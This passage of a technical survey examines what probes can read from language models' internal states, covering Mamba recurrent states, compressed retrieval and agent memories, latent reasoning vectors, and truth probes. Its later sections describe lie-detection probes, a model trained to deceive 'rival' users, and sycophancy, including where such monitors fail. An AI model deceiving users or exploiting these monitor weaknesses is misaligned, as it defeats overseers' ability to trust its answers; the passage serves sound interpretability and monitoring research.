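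The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from one story into another. The right answer was tea, the first drink, in the source story and coffee, the second drink, in the receiving story. Copying the state from a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea". But copying it from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the receiving story, which was not the right answer in either story. In those layers, the state evidently contained "the first drink" rather than the name of any drink.

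This complicates the contrast between form and meaning, because the model uses word order, which is a matter of form, to compute an answer that depends on meaning. If the training stories always mentioned the drinks in the same order, a probe for the answer could succeed in the middle layers just by detecting the marker, and would then fail when the order changed.

Belief probes seem to be sensitive to wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models represent beliefs more reliably as they get larger and after training to follow instructions. The hidden states' representation of the actual situation stays fairly stable when the prompt is reworded, but their representation of another person's beliefs shifts even with changes that should make no difference.

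## What can be read from compressed memory tokens and recurrent states?

A recurrent state or a small set of compressed tokens has a fixed size, so a probe may fail on it because the information the label depends on is no longer there.

### The state and its outputs

In Mamba, the best-known family of recurrent language models, each layer updates a state $h_t$ at every token and computes an output $y_t$ from it:

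$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t u_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ determines how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ determines which parts of the state affect the output. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its current input. Suppose the state is $(4,2)$, $A_t$ halves it, and the new token adds $(0,3)$. The new state is $(2,4)$. With $C_t=(1,1)$ the output is 6, and with $C_t=(2,-1)$ it is 0, so a single output gives only partial information about the state.

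Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested whether a frozen Mamba with 130 million parameters provides usable summaries of sentences. They extracted vectors in four ways:

- Patched-Mamba reads the text in patches of 32 tokens and takes the output at the last token of each patch.
- Mean pooling averages the outputs at all tokens.
- Final state takes the state itself after the whole text. The state is a matrix with 16 columns, which they averaged into one.
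- Orthogonal injection changes the update so that what each token adds is closer to perpendicular to the existing state.

The five tasks were the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, the sentiment of whole reviews, acceptability, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and how similar two sentences are in meaning. The similarity task used no probe, only the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The other four tasks used a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 256 units. The reference model was RoBERTa, a transformer of about the same size.

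| Vector | Sentiment of sentences (accuracy) | Acceptability (Matthews correlation) | Paraphrase (accuracy) | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched-Mamba | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% | 0.9999 |
| Mean pooling | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% | 0.9966 |
| Final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% | 0.9992 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% | 0.9839 |

The cosines are averages over the sentence pairs in the similarity task. Wagh and Singh tried orthogonal injection only on that task, where it made the results worse and left the cosines unchanged. On whole reviews, mean pooling reached 87.2% and a linear classifier on the patch vectors reached 73.7%.

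The most striking result is that the probe, when given the final state, labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not.

### Do near-parallel vectors explain the zero?

Wagh and Singh attribute the zero to the final states pointing in nearly the same direction. In a separate sample of 1,000 sentence pairs, these states had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. Wagh and Singh argue that the probe's input was therefore practically constant, so the probe could only learn to predict the most common label.

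The paper's table contradicts this. A probe with a constant input would also give every film review the same label and be right about half the time, since about half of the reviews are positive. With the final state, the probe was right 79.0% of the time. The Patched-Mamba vectors were even closer to parallel than the final states, yet the probe's Matthews correlation for acceptability was 0.246 with them, almost as high as with mean pooling. The Patched-Mamba vectors also gave the best similarity judgements of all the Mamba vectors.

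A small example shows why near-parallel vectors needn't be a problem for a probe. Let every acceptable sentence have the vector $(100,1)$ and every unacceptable one $(100,-1)$. The cosine is 1 for two sentences with the same label, and for two with different labels it is

$$\frac{100\times100-1\times1}{100^2+1^2}=\frac{9999}{10001}\approx0.9998$$

With equal numbers of both kinds, the mean is about 0.9999, but a linear probe with weights $(0,1)$ labels every sentence correctly. Subtracting the average vector, $(100,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which point in opposite directions.

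A mean cosine of 0.9999 shows that the vectors share a large component, which makes cosines a poor measure of similarity in meaning. The shared component can also make training harder, because the differences that matter are tiny by comparison. Wagh and Singh's probe rescales each vector separately, which doesn't remove a component common to all of them. Subtracting the average of the training vectors first would be a simple way to check whether the zero result came from a failure of training.

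There are at least two other possible explanations. Averaging the 16 columns may have removed the relevant information, since $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have the same average, though Mamba's own $C_t$ could distinguish them. Padding could also explain the result. Wagh and Singh describe the states as drifting together over 128 tokens, but most sentences in the acceptability test are much shorter. If padding made up the difference, the final state may have reflected mainly the padding. They mention excluding padding for Patched-Mamba and mean pooling but not for the final state.

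The probe could reach 79% on sentiment from traces of words such as "awful" in the state, so that result isn't evidence of meaning either. Acceptability usually depends on how the words are arranged, so both results are consistent with a vector from which the probe could recover some vocabulary but no grammar. The sentiment figure also comes from a single training run.

### A label that the state does contain

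In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave the probe the whole state instead of an average. They studied two much larger Mamba-2 models, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt names a person and then lists many people with their professions. From the state at later entries in the list, the probe must recover which of 20 professions the named person has. A probe that detects only which professions the list contains can't identify which one belongs to the named person.

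In one version of the prompt, the word "target" comes before the right entry. This flag adds no information about the profession, but with it the probes were more accurate and succeeded at much earlier layers. The states at one layer of the larger model have about a million numbers, which gives a probe a lot of room to memorize. But the probes had the same capacity in both versions, so the flag must have changed what the model wrote to its state.

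The gate, $\Delta_t$, controls the writing. The model multiplies the old state by $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is negative, and the new content by $\Delta_t$. With $A=-1$, a gate of 0.1 preserves about 90% of the old state, while a gate of 2 preserves only about 14% and writes the new token strongly. Yarden and colleagues tested the gates with phone numbers instead of professions. On long lists, the flag more than doubled the larger model's accuracy. They then copied the gates for just the ten digits of the right number from a run with the flag into a run without it, and accuracy rose nearly to the level with the flag. Copying the gates in the other direction removed the advantage.

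They also trained linear probes to detect whether an entry was the relevant one. With the flag, the probes could detect this from the hidden states within one or two layers. Without it, the probes' accuracy took nearly ten layers to level off, and the gates reflected the information only several layers after that. So at some of the layers that matter most for the answer, a probe can tell from the hidden state that an entry is relevant even though the layer doesn't write it to memory accordingly. Results from probing a recurrent model's hidden states therefore may not hold for its recurrent state.

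### What does Mamba lose?

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the entire text rather than probe for one label at a time. They ran a frozen Mamba over a passage and trained a second Mamba, the decoder, to reconstruct the passage from the first one's final state. They trained a separate decoder for each text length and scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100.

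For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the score fell from 98.6 for 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. The losses were uneven:

| What they compared, at 256 tokens | Result for the smallest model |
|---|---|
| Numbers in news text | 50.8% missing from the reconstruction |
| Names of organizations in news text | 35.8% missing |
| Tweets in Standard American English | score of 65.3 |
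| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | score of 59.7 |
| Ordinary web text | score of 69.7 |
| Mathematics problems | score of 41.6 |
| Random sequences of numbers | score of 0.5 |

A model with 1.4 billion parameters lost far less, with 22.7% of the numbers and 12.3% of the organizations missing.

Hossain and colleagues suspect the training data is the reason. In a sample of it, each distinct number occurred only 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", occurred about 16,000 times. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because a passage of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 contains at most about 4,000 bits, while the state at a single layer of even the smallest model has tens of thousands of values.

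The paper acknowledges that the decoder may cause some of the errors. The decoder can also hide losses, because it is a language model and can often guess a missing "the" from context, but not a price or a date. Texts that were harder to predict lost more tokens. So the results probably overstate how well the state preserves common words, and some of the difference between words and numbers reflects how easy they are to guess. Testing with random numbers prevents guessing, but the decoder had never trained on such sequences, so it may have caused some of the errors on them.

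The pattern is still worrying for labels that depend on meaning, because the state preserves numbers worst, and swapping one number for another often reverses the answer to a question such as "Did Ana pay more than Ben?" The gap between dialects also suggests that a probe on such a state could make more errors on some people's writing than on others'.

### Are Mamba's features the same as a transformer's?

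If Mamba's hidden states were organized like a transformer's, results about probes on transformers might carry over. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they found the most similar of Pythia's 32,768 by comparing where the features were active in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They again measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which here is the number of tokens at which both features were active divided by the number at which at least one was.

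They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. But they count anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after looking at the results, and the highest value for any feature was 0.41. Even the best-matched pair was active together at well under half of the tokens where either was active. Two unrelated features that are each active at 52% of tokens would reach about 0.35 by chance:

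$$\frac{0.52^2}{0.52+0.52-0.52^2}\approx0.35$$

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs, so it is unclear whether their figures show any alignment at all.

They also suggest that Mamba's limited memory affects how it handles formatting more than how it handles meaning. They base this on the three features that fell below the threshold, including one for the "External links" headings at the end of Wikipedia articles and one for slashes in web addresses. But the features describe Mamba's hidden states, not its recurrent state, so they provide little evidence about what the memory preserves.

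### Compressed tokens and overflow

Soft compression replaces a text with a few vectors that a language model takes as input, while hard compression deletes some of the words and keeps the rest. Systems that look up documents before answering use soft compression to save space. One of them, xRAG, represents each passage by a single vector. The search engine has already computed a vector for the passage, and a small trained network converts it into an input for a frozen model with 7 billion parameters.

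Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied when this goes wrong. They define overflow for question $i$ as

$$O_i=\mathbf 1\big(T_i^{\text{ref}}=1\ \wedge\ T_i(C_i)=0\big)$$

where $T_i^{\text{ref}}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly from the full text, and $T_i(C_i)$ is 1 if it answers correctly from the compressed version $C_i$. In other words, overflow means that compression turned a right answer into a wrong one.

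This definition is based on the model's answers, though Belikova and colleagues interpret overflow as missing information. The model may also fail because it can't extract information that the vector does contain. It may also answer a trivia question correctly despite a useless vector, because it learned the answer in training.

They trained probes to predict overflow on three sets of questions. The table gives the AUC before the language model has processed anything.

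| Input to the probe | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and predictability of the text | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Saturation statistics | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Passage vector | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Passage vector and question vector | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Saturation statistics measure how evenly a vector's values are spread, on the theory that an overfull vector looks like noise. They distinguish compressed tokens from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.95 but barely predict overflow.

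Adding the question raises the AUC to about 0.72 on average. Belikova and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a mismatch between what the vector contains and what the question asks for. However, they also found that linear probes do about as well as non-linear ones, and a linear probe on two vectors placed side by side can't detect a mismatch. For a passage $x$ and a question $q$ it computes

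$$w_x\cdot x+w_q\cdot q+b$$

which adds a score for the passage to a score for the question. Suppose one passage vector has preserved a price but not a colour, and another has preserved the colour but not the price. For the first passage, the colour question should get the higher overflow score, and for the second, the price question should. No fixed pair of question scores can achieve both.

So the gain from adding the question probably means that some questions are harder than others whatever the passage. A probe given only the question would measure this, but the published results don't include one. The AUC was hardly any higher, at 0.71 to 0.73, with hidden states from inside the language model, where attention can combine the passage and the question.

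A compressed memory can be enough to answer one question but not another, even if these probes don't detect the difference. If "Ana paid 42 dollars for a red bicycle" becomes a vector that preserves the bicycle and its colour but not the price, there is overflow for "How much did she pay?" but not for "What colour was it?" A probe's success on one label is therefore weak evidence about whether the memory would support another.

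### The latent memories of agents

In *FocusMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system for AI agents that operate websites by looking at the screen and clicking. The system compresses records of earlier tasks, and of earlier steps in the current task, into blocks of eight vectors. To test what a block contains, they had the agent's frozen 8-billion-parameter model answer questions from the block alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 0 to 100. They call these tests probes, but the tests don't use small classifiers, and the agent's model is large enough to guess and infer a good deal by itself.

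The scores below are for 200 records of completed tasks.

| How they trained the memory | General content | Decisions and outcomes | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the next action only | 54.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| Also to support general descriptions | 68.9 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Also to support questions about the agent's task | 60.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| All of these | 74.6 | 74.1 | 70.3 |

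The table has no score for answers without memory, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The differences between scores are more informative because the same model answered in every case. Memory trained only to help with the next action preserved the least information, and training on one kind of question helped most with questions of that kind.

Another experiment used 100 decisions that the agent had got wrong without memory. Annotators marked the most relevant part of a helpful record, and the researchers then added more and more of the surrounding steps. They compared fixed blocks of vectors with blocks recomputed for each decision. When a block had to represent the whole record instead of only the relevant part, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 percentage points with fixed blocks, even those of 16 vectors. With recomputed blocks, it fell by 12 points for blocks of 4 vectors and 6 points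 for blocks of 16.

The adaptable blocks have an advantage because the system computes them from the encoded record when the decision is already known. They show that the record still contained the relevant information, and that compressing it before its purpose was known lost some of that information or made it hard to use. A probe on the fixed block would measure the results of that compression, not what the agent could recover from its records.

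### Do latent reasoning vectors contain reasoning?

Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps. Latent reasoning models instead feed the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, typically about six times, before they answer. These hidden states are a working memory for intermediate results, so probes can test whether they contain those results. Two widely studied methods are Coconut, which replaces written steps with vectors one by one during training, and CODI, which trains the model to match the hidden state it reaches after written reasoning.

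On some tasks, models hardly need the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the latent reasoning early and found that on two sets of logic puzzles the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98% of those steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped the vectors between unrelated multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3 8B with Coconut, accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning instead, it fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They also report that Coconut models readily learned shortcuts, such as favouring an answer option that was often correct in training. On such tasks, the answer can't depend much on anything a probe finds in the vectors.

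Arithmetic is different because the models do need the latent vectors for it. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, a woman solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. They used the model's output step to convert each latent vector into its ten most likely words, and found 30, 40 and 70 in the right order. Across four models, they found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly, if numbers in the question could count as inputs to a step. They found one in 24 to 36% of the problems it answered incorrectly. The best of five random solutions from other problems appeared 2 to 8% of the time.

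Those random solutions are a fairly easy control, since most of their numbers have nothing to do with the question. Wrong combinations of the right numbers, such as 10 × 8, would be a harder test. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed as they should. In 67% of the problems that the smaller Coconut model answered correctly, they could reconstruct a solution in which every step passed all three of these checks. This is good evidence that the vectors reflect the content of the problem, though, as the researchers point out, it doesn't prove that the model computes its answer from them.

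*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) goes further, describing latent vectors as "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning. Part of the evidence is that a linear function of the latent vectors predicts the vectors of the written steps with high cosine similarity. As the Mamba example showed, vectors with a large shared component have high cosine similarity whatever their content, so the result should be compared with the similarity for a step from a different problem.

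The clearest test of intermediate results comes from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, who trained a small CODI model on a task in which every step depends on the one before. Starting from $s_1=x_1$, the model has to compute

$$s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is $3\times4+1=13$, and the final step gives $13\times5+1=66$, which leaves a remainder of 16 as the answer. With three inputs, a linear probe recovered the intermediate result from all six latent vectors with near certainty. With four inputs, it could recover both intermediate results. With five or more, it could recover only the last one or two, and giving the model more latent vectors didn't reliably change this.

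The model may be using a shortcut that the task allows. If the next input is 10, the intermediate results 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the difference between them no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge results in this way, so the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no results ever merged. On long sequences, accuracy then dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. They found the same pattern with arbitrary lookup tables instead of arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on prime numbers themselves.

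They also tested whether the readable results affected the answer. In runs with a wrong second input, they replaced one latent vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a correct run. Replacing the first vector restored the right answer in about 80% of cases, and replacing the second did so in about 70%. Replacing a later one never did, although the probe could read the intermediate result there just as well. The earlier vectors still contained the wrong result, so this doesn't show that the model ignores all the later ones. When the answer could draw on only one latent vector, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The fifth and sixth were not, so the correct intermediate result that the probe read there contributed little or nothing to the answer.

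## Do truth probes keep working when the wording changes?

No word or construction marks a statement as true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have the same grammar and differ in one ordinary word, but only the first is true. The label also depends on facts that the text doesn't supply. A probe trained on statements about cities can't learn from them where the Bank of Montreal has its headquarters, so if it also labels statements about companies correctly, the knowledge must come from the model. In this respect, truth is a better test than stories about keys and boxes, where a strong probe could work out the answer from the words.

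A probe can still label statements correctly by detecting a property that only correlates with truth. It might detect words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France", or the probability the model assigns to a statement, which is usually higher for true statements than for false ones. Such a probe can fail when a change in wording, such as adding "not", breaks the correlation.

### The first truth probes

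Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They made most of the false ones by taking a property from another row of the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on a language model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth, with an average accuracy of 71% for one model and 83% for another. The same classifier reached only 54% with BERT's vectors, so the wording of the statements can't have revealed much about which were true.

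In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, not negated | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
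| Other topics, not negated | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| All topics, plus negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |
| Other topics, not negated | Companies | 72–77% |
| Other topics, not negated | Negated statements about companies | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated scientific facts | Negated statements about companies | 57–63% |

Accuracy below 50% is worse than chance, as we would expect from a probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together and ignores the negation. Adding negated statements on another topic to the training data helped only a little, even though that data also included the unnegated version of every test statement.

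### A probe made from two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements and a simpler probe. Each of their main datasets follows one template, for example "The Spanish word '...' means '...'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The probe is the one that Li and Kim later used for grammaticality, here with the averages of true statements ($\mu^+$) and false ones ($\mu^-$) and a centred hidden state $x$:

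$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

The direction of $\theta$ can differ from the direction ordinary training finds. Suppose true statements are at $(1,0)$ and false ones at $(-1,0)$, and some other feature, such as city size, shifts each statement by a varying multiple of $(1,1)$. Ordinary training tends towards the weights $(1,-1)$, because they cancel the shift and separate the two groups perfectly. The difference of means, $\theta$, is $(2,0)$, the direction in which truth changes the hidden state. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark replace $\theta^\top x$ with $\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the two groups. Here, this correction turns the weights towards $(1,-1)$.

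In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so word overlap can't explain the transfer.

Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes merely detect probable text by training other probes on non-factual passages that ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words but −0.89 for their negations, because the right translation is probable even after "does not mean", where it makes the statement false. The probability probes did well on the unnegated statements but worse than guessing on some datasets where the correlation was negative. The truth probes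 must therefore use something other than probability, though it could still be a property closely related to truth. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Models may represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear near other true ones, and false near false. The network first memorized individual facts and much later began to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next.

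### Truth and polarity

Marks and Tegmark also plotted how true and false statements separate in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and the negations of those statements separated in the opposite direction. The two directions were at right angles in the middle layers and lined up in later layers.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They found two directions, a general truth direction $t_G$ and a direction $t_P$ that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, with $\tau=1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $p=1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated, the part of the hidden state that concerns truth is

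$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

If $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$, true affirmative statements are at $(1,2)$ and false ones are at $(-1,-2)$. A difference-of-means probe trained only on these statements has direction $(2,4)$. A true negated statement is at $(1,-2)$ and scores $2-8=-6$, so the probe labels it false. A false negated statement scores $+6$, so the probe labels it true. The probe therefore labels all affirmative statements correctly but all negated ones incorrectly. If the training data contains both kinds in equal numbers, the difference of means becomes $(2,0)$, which gives the right label in all four cases.

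Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this account, and it is still a linear probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as measuring how far a hidden state lies along a truth direction and a polarity direction, then applying a logistic function to a weighted sum of the two numbers. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. It also detected lies that a model told in realistic conversations with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe trained on the same simple statements.

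Changes other than negation could also reverse a direction. A reader of the summary asked whether $t_G$ might itself be a mixture that would fail on, for example, French text. The author who replied couldn't rule this out, but pointed to successful tests on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

### Retraining the probe on altered text

When a probe fails on reworded statements, the hidden states may still separate true from false, but along a different direction. Suppose true and false statements are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in their original wording, and at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ after rewording. The old probe can't tell the reworded statements apart, but a new probe trained on them would separate them perfectly. If rewording instead moved all the statements close to $(0,0)$, a new probe would do badly too.

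In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe for each altered version of a dataset and tested it on held-out statements with the same alteration, so a poor score reflects the hidden states rather than the probe's failure to transfer from one wording to another.

They studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four main datasets:

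- True-False contains the statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected.
- MMLU contains exam questions, of which the main results cover eleven subjects.
- OpenBookQA contains science questions that often require some reasoning.
- TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

For the last three, each item was a question followed by a right or wrong answer. The alterations were one to five typos, stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, negation, translation into French or Spanish, and word order like Yoda's, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

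They compared a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True), a method that uses no probe. In P(True), the prompt contains six examples and then a multiple-choice question about whether the statement is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "correct" relative to "incorrect".

As a common scale for the alterations, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$:

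$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one tenth, the text's perplexity is 10. High perplexity suggests that the text is unlike the training data. This can be checked for OLMo because its training data are public. The correlation between a dataset's average perplexity and how densely its six-token sequences occur in the training data was −0.69.

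### How far did the scores fall?

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the four datasets, the non-linear probe's AUC started between 0.75 and 0.98. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and the table gives the slope of that decline for the same model.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
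| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The linear and non-linear probes declined at similar rates, so the extra capacity did not help the non-linear probe cope with altered text.

These slopes show that the scores fall, but they are a poor measure of how much. They reach −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, so they can't be drops in AUC, which can't exceed 1. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor equals a correlation and can't go below −1.

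Comparisons between models are also uncertain. For the linear and non-linear probes, slopes were negative on every dataset for the eight OLMo and Llama models but mostly close to zero for the two Gemma models. Gemma may be more robust, but a slope can also be flat because the probe had little accuracy to lose, or because perplexity varies more widely in that model. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes because it had little accuracy to lose, with an AUC of only 0.59 on the original True-False statements.

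The steep slope on MMLU is probably due partly to the choice of subjects. In a breakdown by subject, the five with the longest questions (law, medicine and three kinds of history) had the five steepest slopes. The main results cover eleven subjects, including the three history ones. Since these long questions already have low perplexity, a small rise in perplexity may reflect a lot of damage.

### Negation and translation

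Unlike the other alterations, negation changed neither the average perplexity nor the AUC of retrained probes, although it lowered the score of P(True). Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probes, not the representation. This fits the account of truth and polarity. In the example above, a probe trained on negated statements easily separates the true ones, at $(1,-2)$, from the false ones, at $(-1,2)$.

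However, a probe trained only on negated statements can use the same shortcut in reverse. It could learn that statements with "Paris" and "France" are false and those with "Paris" and "Japan" are true, and do as well as before without representing truth. Only training and testing on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements would rule this out.

Translation lowered the AUC even though perplexity hardly changed, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity is only part of the explanation. The model may predict French well and still have learned fewer of these facts in a form it can recover from French text.

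### Did the alterations destroy the meaning?

Typos can remove information from a statement as well as change its form. If five random changes fall in the name of a small town, no reader could tell which country the town is in, and a probe should fail. Stray punctuation every five characters also breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Some of the decline may therefore reflect lost information rather than a fragile representation of truth.

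This objection applies less to the Yoda word order, which keeps the words intact but still lowered the AUC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. A good translation also preserves meaning. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are artificial, and that natural but uncommon paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to generate reliably. The study does not show how much worse a truth probe would do when someone puts an ordinary statement into the passive.

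The choice of layer may exaggerate the decline. Haller and colleagues picked the layer where probes did best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to recover the meaning of a misspelt sentence, a probe on a later layer would do better.

Gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the decline. Haller and colleagues tested this by selecting the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in their original form. The AUC was higher on these than on the full set, but it declined at least as steeply. The slope of the non-linear probe was −0.67 on the selected questions and −0.53 on all of them, and for P(True) the figures were −0.67 and −0.59. These slopes are much flatter than those for MMLU in the table, so only the comparison within this check is informative.

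The check doesn't show that the model can still identify the fact in the altered question. P(True) relies on the model's own answer about whether a statement is true, and it declined along with the probes. If the model can no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, a failing probe reflects the model accurately. The problem would then be in what the model computes from unusual text, and a better probe couldn't fix it.

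### The truth or the expected answer?

Besides rewording statements, researchers can use a task that separates truth from the features that accompany it in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1", and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter always stands for 1.

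On trials with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always equal. A probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whether the experimenter calls them "truth" or "expected answer", so the data can't determine which of the two it will track with rivals. There the two labels are opposites, and for any probe

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Probes read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUC for truth of 0.006 when tested on rivals, so their rankings were almost perfectly reversed. Probes trained on both allies and rivals, always with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show that the truth is hidden or lost.

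Jayabahu compares this with the account of Bürger and colleagues. The rival acts like the word "not", because training on only one value of the second variable leaves the direction ambiguous. But this ambiguity doesn't always make the probes fail. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit, and the probes trained on allies still reached AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples. They also needed labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. A more basic limitation is that the prompt contains the bit. The probe could read the bit by layer 4, so it may have found only a copy of the prompt.

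Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts from which the model has to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21, and defines the bit as 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals but not trained to, the probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. Probes trained on two templates recovered the bit in two others with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on. This is better evidence that the probes recover a label that depends on meaning, although the new templates required the same kind of comparison, and in this version the models lied only some of the time.

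Another of Jayabahu's experiments suggests a problem with retraining probes. Llama-3.1-8B played a version of the game under 14 different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. When Jayabahu retrained the probe on the ally trials for each wording, its AUC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on the ally trials for another wording and kept unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes labelled every held-out ally trial correctly, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. So a change in a retrained probe's score may come from the probe rather than the hidden states. Haller and colleagues largely avoid this problem by testing each probe on the kind of text it was trained on, but a high score could then reflect either truth or something that coincides with it in that text.

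Probes can also fail when the kind of honesty changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones specific to a single domain. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth. However, training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked across them.

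### Models in character

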